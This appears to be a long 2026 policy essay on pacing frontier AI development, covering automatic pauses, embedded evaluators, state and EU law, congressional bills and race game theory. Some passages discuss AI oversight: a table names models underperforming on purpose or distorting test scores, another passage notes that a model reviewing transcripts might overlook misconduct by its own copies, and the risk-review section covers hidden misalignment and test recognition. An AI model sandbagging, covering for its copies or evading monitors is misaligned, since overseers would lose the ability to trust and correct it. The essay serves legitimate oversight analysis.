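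Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that the pauses were a good first step but that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. Predictability also matters inside a company, because staff who know what will stop a training run can plan for it and don't have to persuade an executive in the middle of a crisis.

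For small decisions, such as when to first stop an agent, both companies already rely on rules written in advance, presumably because an agent can do a lot of damage while people discuss what to do. OpenAI's new monitoring is designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and pauses the activity automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic's monitor blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

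A false alarm wastes far less there than it would in a large training run, so the same approach can't simply be scaled up. A company could, however, make the start of a pause automatic and still use its judgement to decide how long the pause should last. For example, it could promise to stop all training and internal use of a model for 72 hours whenever that model reached the internet without permission, and to resume only after someone outside the development team had examined the evidence. A false alarm would then lose three days of training, the same amount that Anthropic threw away in February.

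## Outside checks and legal force

Developers make most of their safety promises about work that outsiders never see. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers for stopping Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. Someone testing the public product would have had no reason to suspect this. The public learned of it because Anthropic disclosed it in its August risk report. If a less forthcoming company had such a lapse, the public would need an outsider with access to the company's records, or a law requiring the company to report it, to find out.

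### What an outsider would have to see

An evaluator can confirm some promises from records alone, for example by checking whether researchers used a new model during a 14-day wait, but deciding whether a safeguard is "adequate" requires judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute.

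| Commitment | Records that would help to confirm it | What an evaluator could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Test transcripts for internal models, data on the pace of progress | A model that underperforms on purpose |
| Conditional halt | Training logs from every cluster, before and after the trigger | A run on a cluster missing from the logs |
| Waiting period | Date of the last change to the weights, log of each team's use of the model | Research with late checkpoints or with the model's output |
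| Capability ceiling | Scores on private tests, training code | Deliberate distortion of the scores |
| Resources for safety | Computing budgets, staff assignments, samples of agents' work | Product work under a safety label |
| Containment | Network settings, access lists, records of outbound traffic | A mistake in an outside tester's system |

Even a purely factual promise can be laborious to check, because the evaluator often has to show that something didn't happen. Suppose 1% of the sessions in which staff use a new model during a waiting period are forbidden capability research. If an evaluator reads *n* sessions chosen at random:

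*chance of finding a violation = 1 − (1 − share of violations)ⁿ*

If 1% of sessions break the promise, an evaluator who reads 300 sessions has a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If only 0.1% do, the chance falls to 26%, and the evaluator would have to read about 3,000 sessions to get back to 95%.

This works only if the log is complete. An evaluator could test that by comparing the logged work with the capacity of the company's clusters. For example, 100,000 processors provide 33.6 million processor-hours in 14 days. If the logs account for 31 million and about 1.7 million are normally idle, then 0.9 million are unexplained, enough to run about 2,700 processors for the whole wait. Poor bookkeeping might explain the gap, but the evaluator could ask the company about those hours.

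Evaluators can face more records than people have time to read. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents to 481 million transcripts, an automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Six people working full time and reading one transcript a minute would need about 14 years to read the flagged ones. Evaluators will therefore have to use AI for most of the reading, and they have good reason not to rely only on the company's own model, which might overlook misconduct by other copies of itself.

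### From visiting testers to embedded evaluators

Outside testers now see much more than they used to. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For a pilot review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

The companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to assess companies periodically instead of waiting for each release. This works better during periods of rapid capability gain, since the most dangerous model may be one the company hasn't released. But each company decided what private information METR could publish.

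An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with access close to that of an employee. In September, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. He wanted them to report incidents, assess training processes as well as finished models, and check whether companies keep their commitments. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* similarly calls for outside assessment of training runs.

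Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work on these terms. OpenAI followed in mid-November with four organisations. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception and sabotage), Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks).

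| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| What the company may redact | Information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures | Confidential information |
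| Freedom to publish | Anthropic has no veto, and METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI may request delays |

Anthropic's terms look stronger on access and redaction, while OpenAI gets a wider range of expertise. "Confidential information" could cover nearly anything inside a company, so much depends on how OpenAI uses that right. Delays also matter, because if a new generation of models arrives every two months, a finding that OpenAI holds back for two months will describe a model its researchers have already replaced.

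Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and it gives its evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Hugging Face is in early discussions with Anthropic about a similar role, and Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, stressed that access isn't enough without expertise and repeatable tests.

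### What access has revealed

METR's assessment of the acceleration at Anthropic is the best example so far of what people inside a company can learn. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that exceeding a factor of two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

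The public statement sounded more confident than the private one about a figure close to Anthropic's own threshold, though it was not false. Readers of the public report could not have known about the difference.

Anthropic redacted METR's key evidence under a right to remove *any* non-public information from this assessment, which was much broader than the right it had announced in October. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. October's narrower categories might not have made much difference, because some of the withheld details may well concern model architectures, which Anthropic can redact under either set of terms.

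SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that the arrangement can't work because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

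The staffing objection is hard to dismiss, because the METR team at Anthropic amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could hire more, since it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. It doesn't depend on Anthropic for income, and took no payment for the assessment apart from free use of the company's models. It has also published findings that Anthropic can't have welcomed, including that the company's July models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold. This is decent evidence that friendship with Anthropic hasn't stopped METR from publishing unwelcome findings, though it can't show what a more distant evaluator would have found.

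Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its examiners, Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, though doing so might hurt its reputation somewhat.

Embedding evaluators also creates a security risk. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. As evaluators gain access to more of a developer's secrets, they become more attractive targets for theft.

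### METR's review of misalignment risk

In October, METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, without employee-like access, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither.

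Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" in February to "low". It argued that its models probably don't have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if it had. The assessment focused on Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low. It based this less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training than on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That argument gets weaker with every generation of models. If progress is fast, it could no longer hold within months, and Anthropic would then have to rely on the evidence METR found less convincing.

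METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Ruling out misalignment is difficult partly because one error could undermine several lines of evidence at once. Anthropic combines four lines of evidence, including its experience with earlier models and its tests of current ones, to argue that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely". Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". If each had an independent 30% chance of misleading Anthropic, all four would do so less than 1% of the time. But if one error could undermine all four, the chance could be as high as 30%. Anthropic acknowledges one possible error of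 this kind, which is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

METR had reached a similar verdict in May on a different part of the February report, agreeing with Anthropic's conclusion but not with its evidence. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of its own tests of the model and the lack of any public reports that the model had automated research in a key field. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", a mistake that outsiders need the underlying data to catch.

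### Whether staff can report a breach

Evaluators can't read everything, so they depend on employees to tell them where to look. Anthropic says it encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. At OpenAI, a dispute in October raised doubts about how safely employees can do this.

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking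 to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what permission they had. A company has to be able to punish real leaks, especially if stolen secrets could help a reckless rival. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, an employee who sees a broken promise may now hesitate to mention it to an evaluator. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement on safety. Embedded assessors began work at the company only weeks later. It would help if OpenAI told staff in writing what they may share with these assessors and promised not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

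California law protects some disclosures by employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious AI risks. They may report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the state's AI safety law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. METR isn't on that list, so a researcher who takes the same concern to an embedded evaluator may have less protection than one who takes it to the government.

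### Laws that turn a policy into a duty

California's safety law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. These developers must also send summaries of their assessments of these internal risks to the state, by default every three months.

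SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own safety framework but allows it to change that framework. If the change is material, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. The law would not have prevented this, because the company published its new framework and its reasons.

A promise made outside the framework may not become a legal duty. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic introduced a separate document for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Anthropic promised a 14-day wait in an essay, so ending the wait early would probably break no law unless the company adds it to its legal framework. Lying about the wait could violate SB 53, which forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic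 risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that ban and brought the law close to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

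The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever their own policies contain. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice, whose signatories agree to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Among these laws, this comes closest to a conditional halt, although each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026 and can order a company to withdraw a model from the market.

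| Law | Does it cover internal deployment? | May a company rewrite its own policy? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, in the framework and in regular summaries to the state | Yes, if it publishes the changes and its reasons | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, on terms close to California's | Yes, if it publishes the changes and its reasons | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
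| EU AI Act and code of practice | Partly: it covers models on their way to the EU market, but probably not a model kept purely for internal research | Yes, but it must notify the EU's AI Office and still meet the Act's requirements | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American laws cover internal use, but their fines are tiny for companies of this size. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every eleven minutes. The EU could fine the same developer up to $1.5 billion, but its rules cover internal use only in part and are weakest for models that a company never sells. Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release, may be such a model.

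California, New York and the EU do not limit how fast capabilities may rise. The two states mostly require disclosure. The EU can slow a developer by keeping a model off its market, but the developer might still use that model to build the next one.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that these controls work, bring in an independent outside evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of it.

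The four layers would be a sensible structure for checking promises about pace, but the accord contains none. It doesn't limit training or internal deployment, and it creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. According to the text, the measures may eventually become law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

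Less than two weeks earlier, Karpf (2026) had asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position can propose good rules, but it shouldn't decide whether it has followed them.

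### Amodei's outline and the bills in Congress

Amodei's November essay proposes that Congress make many of these checks compulsory. It lists five elements: compulsory risk assessments, tests and audits of models, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit meant to stop AI from improving itself without people, and broader measures to pace frontier development. The speed limit is the 60 to 90 day wait before a much stronger model can help build the next one. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block risky training. The speed limit and the power to block training would govern the pace of progress, while assessments, audits and evaluators would mainly show whether companies were following the rules.

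He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He would also keep existing liability, so that complying wouldn't by itself exempt a company from paying for harm. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points.

Anthropic had circulated a weaker bill in Congress weeks before. Under that draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and federal law would have overridden some state laws (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considered the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have replaced so much state law. Anthropic said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. Amodei's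 essay is better on both blocking power and state law, but it is an outline, and the text of a bill would show how much of it the company supports.

As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, allow the government to block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

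| Proposal | Distinctive measures | Effect on the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Internal controls, outside evaluators and board oversight, all voluntary | None: it concerns checking |
| Amodei's outline | Compulsory assessments and embedded evaluators, a waiting period, power to block risky training | Direct, through the wait and the power to block |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Only if the regulator blocks a model |
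| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Delays release, but not necessarily internal use |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, power to require limits on capability growth | Direct, if the regulator uses its power |

The MONITOR Act would strongly protect the public from a dangerous product, but a developer waiting for approval might keep using the model for its own research. A long wait might even encourage this, because the company would want some return on a model it couldn't yet sell.

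Only the SAFE AI Act would let a regulator limit the overall pace of capability growth. It would also give evaluators inside companies the legal backing that METR lacks. But most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, they wouldn't apply until July 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027. If that forecast is right, American developers could enter crunch time with no federal limit on their pace, only the limits they set themselves.

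## Acting alone or waiting for rivals

Until Congress acts, an American developer that slows down during a period of rapid capability gain does so voluntarily, and its rivals may keep going. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore both wrote exceptions into their policies for cases where rivals are careless. Whether such exceptions are reasonable depends on what a company gains by getting ahead, how much it thinks the added danger would harm it, and what it expects its rivals to do.

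### Two kinds of race

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a choice between a careful pace and a faster, riskier one. It was written with the United States and China in mind, but the arithmetic also works for two companies. The winner receives *A* and the loser *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one chooses the faster pace, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either chooses the faster pace, both suffer expected damage *c* from a less safe AI.

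In this invented example, *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2. If both companies slow down, each can expect half of 100 plus half of 20, or 60. A company that races against a slow rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 80%, which adds 24 to its expected payoff before accounting for the danger. Both companies count the danger as a loss of 10. In each cell, the first number is Company 1's payoff.

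| Danger costs each company 10 | Company 2 slows | Company 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 slows** | 60, 60 | 26, 74 |
| **Company 1 races** | 74, 26 | 50, 50 |

Company 1 does better by racing whether its rival slows (74 against 60) or races (50 against 26). The same is true of Company 2, so both race and get 50, although each would get 60 if both slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Even a credible promise to slow from Company 2 wouldn't help, because Company 1 would still do better by racing. The payoffs have to change. A penalty of more than 14 for racing would make mutual slowing stable, and a penalty of more than 24 would make slowing the better choice whatever the other company did.

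Now suppose both companies put the cost of the danger at 40.

| Danger costs each company 40 | Company 2 slows | Company 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 slows** | 60, 60 | −4, 44 |
| **Company 1 races** | 44, −4 | 20, 20 |

Company 1 now prefers to slow if its rival slows (60 against 44), but still prefers to race if its rival races (20 against −4). Both outcomes are stable, and both companies would much rather slow. Game theorists call this a coordination game, or a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. No penalty is necessary here. Each company needs only enough assurance that the other will slow:

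*confidence needed = (0.5 − x)(A − B) ÷ c*

In the example this is 24 ÷ 40, so Company 1 should slow if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same. If the danger meant a loss of 100, the threshold would be 24%. If the loss were less than 24, Company 1 would do better not to slow even if it were certain its rival would, and the companies would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt. Enforcement therefore works in both games, while assurance works only in the stag hunt.

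The companies might disagree about which game they are in. If one puts the danger at 10 and the other at 40, the first races whatever the second does, and the second races because it expects this. A single unworried rival can therefore start a race that a worried company would prefer to avoid.

How much the winner keeps also matters. If the loser could quickly copy the winner's AI and *B* rose from 20 to 70, racing would be worth only 9, and even a danger of 10 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

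Both tables assume that the danger is the same whether one company races or two do. Under that assumption, a company that slows alone gives up its chance of winning and makes nobody safer. But if its slowing cut the danger from 40 to less than 16, it would do better to slow even while its rival raced. Much of the argument about stopping alone is about how large that cut would be.

### Why promises get harder to keep

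Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate, because each can punish the other later for cheating. But in the model by Abraham and colleagues, the race ends when somebody builds artificial general intelligence. Suppose the companies in the first table each choose a pace and stick to it. Slowing together is then stable only if it earns each company enough more along the way than racing alone would. The extra per round must be at least 14 times the chance that the race ends in that round, divided by the chance that it doesn't. This minimum rises from 0.7 when the chance of ending is 5% to 14 when it is 50%, so a promise to slow down is much harder to keep when artificial general intelligence is close.

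A company that decides one model at a time may also miss the dilemma. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones in every round. Over the whole race, safe play earns 59 and unsafe play earns 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Safe play therefore earns more on average once the accumulated risk of disaster passes about 13%, but players can't see this from the payoffs of any single round.

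*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety methods improve at a steady rate, and whenever the leading firm gets ahead of them, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. If that risk is low, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. If it is moderate, racing and keeping a safe pace are both stable. If it is high, a safe pace is stable but constant racing isn't. Self-interested firms could therefore slow down without government intervention, provided they knew the risk was high. The model assumes they do know, which is a strong assumption because AI companies disagree about how dangerous their own systems are.

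In one middling-risk example, a leader slows to the pace of safety work until its rival catches up, finds that the rival is still racing, and resumes. It earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. The figure depends on parameters chosen for illustration, but the example shows that a failed attempt to slow down need not be ruinous.

### What a lead can pay for

Suppose a company has a 12-week lead over its rival and stops all capability research for six weeks. If the rival continues at the same pace, the company loses half its lead. A second six-week stop would eliminate the rest. A company determined to stay ahead can therefore stop alone for less than 12 weeks in total, even if the safety work takes longer.

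The lead also shrinks if the rival speeds up, because a lead is the time the rival needs to reach the company's present capability. If the rival doubles its pace, the lead is cut in half.

| Lead at the rival's present pace | After a six-week stop, if the rival's pace is unchanged | After a six-week stop, if the rival's pace doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | Behind | Behind |
| 12 weeks | 6 weeks | None |
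| 26 weeks | 20 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 52 weeks | 46 weeks | 20 weeks |

The bottom two rows match Amodei's estimate that American developers are seldom more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The gaps between American developers are closer to the second row, and perhaps the first. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic will probably have less than a month of lead to use when it matters most.

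These figures are for a complete stop, and a company that delays one training run while its research continues loses less. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to distil (train their own models on) and worse algorithms to steal. If half of a rival's progress came from copying, and the copying ended as soon as the leader stopped, a six-week stop would shorten the lead by only three weeks. But a rival three months behind still has three months of the leader's work to copy, so it would not slow down immediately. People also disagree about how much copying contributes. Reuters reported in November, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that one US official saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while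 two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

### The argument over stopping alone

The blogger Scott Alexander started the main public debate on this in autumn 2026 with *Against SURA*, a post arguing that "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" is a mistake. SURA's supporters want companies that take the danger seriously to stop even if their rivals don't, employees to quit, and countries to ban or restrict AI progress even if others continue.

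Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises Alexander's argument before attacking it. Plan A is to work for a global pause, and Plan C covers everything people might do without one. Alexander prefers Plan A but expects it to fail, so he thinks many good futures will depend on Plan C. Plan C needs frontier companies run and staffed by people who care about alignment. If those people stop or resign, the companies left at the frontier will be the ones that worry least. Alexander therefore wants people to support Plan A while keeping Plan C viable. He thinks SURA sacrifices Plan C for Plan A, and he doubts that it even helps Plan A.

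Under Plan C, as Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the careful companies would race to widen their lead, then pause together just before AI becomes dangerously capable. They would use that lead to make one AI as safe as possible and release it just before the careless companies catch up.

Under this plan, a company with a 12-week lead has about 12 weeks for the safety effort at the end, or six if the careless companies have doubled their pace. That may be enough if alignment turns out to be fairly easy. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. If he is right, no company's current lead is nearly long enough. The plan also delays the joint pause until companies are closest to what they are racing to build, which is when a promise to pause is hardest to keep.

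Mowshowitz accepts that one should prepare for Plan A to fail, and considers this Alexander's best point. He denies that most actions force a choice between the plans. He thinks quitting while raising the alarm obviously works, and he expects moderate forms of SURA to help even Plan C, though he isn't certain of that. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September is some evidence that quitting this way works, because it prompted the company's alignment science lead to say publicly that Anthropic had no plan yet. It is less clear that the admission changed anything Anthropic did.

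He also says that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have "a damn good reason" to continue.

Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects on different grounds. He applies a test from Alexander's earlier writing, which is to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. He argues that racing to stay ahead of less trustworthy people fails this test because nearly everyone in the race thinks the others are less trustworthy. He therefore considers Plan C equivalent in practice to the openly nationalist plan to win the race, though he sees Plan C's supporters as more thoughtful and better intentioned.

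In the coordination game, Buterin's rule is right if both companies follow it, because each gets 60 instead of 20. But a company that follows it against a rival that will race regardless gets −4, so Alexander could accept the principle and still worry about the rival. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He acknowledges that those companies may fail to arrange one. He and Buterin therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, and mainly about what a company may do while no such agreement exists.

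Soares (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, is unsure whether expecting to be safer than others can make it moral to build a technology that threatens everyone. But he is confident that anyone who builds it for that reason must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. By that standard, a company that says it can't stop because of its rivals should be pressing hard in public for rules that would stop them all, which outsiders can check.

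In a passage from his November essay that Lifland quotes, Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be safe. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Unlike the promises in Anthropic's formal policy, this one has no exception for careless rivals. But it applies only if the company's own leaders change their minds, which nobody outside the company could confirm or demand.

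### A pause that can end

A company can pause temporarily instead of racing or stopping for good. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, one frontier company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. It keeps its staff, moves them to alignment and product work, and resumes if others don't pause in response. It can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors, and adapt the definition as others join.

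The coordination game shows why a short pause could be a good bet. Suppose both companies are racing and each has a payoff of 20. A short pause would lower the first company's payoff by 3 if its rival ignored it, but would raise both payoffs to 60 if the rival followed. The pause is worth trying if the chance that the rival follows is above 7%, far below the 60% the company would need before slowing for good. In the prisoner's dilemma that chance is close to zero, because the rival gains by continuing to race. A failed pause could therefore be evidence that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, though a rival might also ignore a pause because it didn't notice in time or didn't believe it.

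Irving argues that a promise to pause if rivals do is no easier to get from a company than a promise to pause first. To keep the conditional promise, the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and why, which companies seldom do. Under Irving's version, a company can start its pause without judging its rivals' behaviour. It must still judge whether they have followed before it resumes, but by then it has already paused and they have had a chance to respond.

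Lifland wants the United States to do something similar. It would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing.

### Pulling rivals upward

In his September essay, Amodei describes a middle way between abstaining and racing recklessly, in which a company shows it can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that companies start to compete on safety. There is some evidence that this works. Other companies adopted frontier safety policies soon after Anthropic did, and OpenAI announced embedded evaluators a month after Anthropic did. Even CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, grants that it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety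 practices.

Publishing a policy or giving an evaluator a laptop uses up almost none of a company's lead, but a long delay gives up ground to any rival that doesn't delay too. OpenAI, for instance, proposed shared capability ceilings but did not promise to observe one alone. One company's example probably does lead others to adopt measures that barely affect their lead, but there is little sign yet that it leads them to adopt measures that would use up much of it.

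Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since he isn't worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require competitors to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already has. He also argues that the company can revise the proposals whenever they get in its way. He would rather the government set the terms, and cites former regulator Lina Khan's point that the Federal Trade Commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

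A rule that benefits Anthropic might still be a good rule. If careful companies could never gain from regulation, they would have no commercial reason to support it. Karpf's objection is strongest for promises that only the company itself enforces, because a company that sets its own pace can change it once a rival gets close.

### What the companies promised and what they asked for

Anthropic's call in June for an option to slow or pause came from one company and didn't say when anyone should use the option.

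The July open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had much wider support. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces the text, which 1,224 employees of frontier companies had signed by the next day. Fudenberg and Koh put the later total at more than 1,300. The signatories warned that AI research might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the methods and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier".

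The signers included Amodei and Kaplan from Anthropic, Pachocki from OpenAI, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. By one count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. There was no support from xAI.

Signing the letter didn't commit anyone to slowing down. Mowshowitz considers this a strength, because people could agree to prepare the tools for a slowdown without agreeing that it was time to use them. Soares, whom he quotes, found the letter decent but too soft. Soares argued that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and the engineers wouldn't begin a joint statement by praising better commutes. A reader of Mowshowitz's post doubted that the letter would be effective, because employees'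 letters tend to work when they put pressure on the employees' own management, and this one was addressed to the government.

In September, Amodei called for slower progress and committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators. Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon expressed support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Supporting a slowdown in principle commits a company to very little, because a chief executive can sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still intend not to slow down until rivals do.

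| Statement | What the companies or signers promised | What they asked of others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Nothing specific | An option for the world to slow or pause |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | Nothing about their own pace | US support for an international effort to build pacing tools |
| OpenAI's endorsement of the letter, July | That it "hoped" to contribute to this work | That the US government lead it |
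| Amodei, September | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Common rules for developers in democratic countries, and coordination with China |
| Altman, Hassabis and Musk, September | Support for the idea | Nothing specific |
| Amodei, November | A 14-day wait and a six-week delay to one training run | A law requiring longer waits of every frontier developer |
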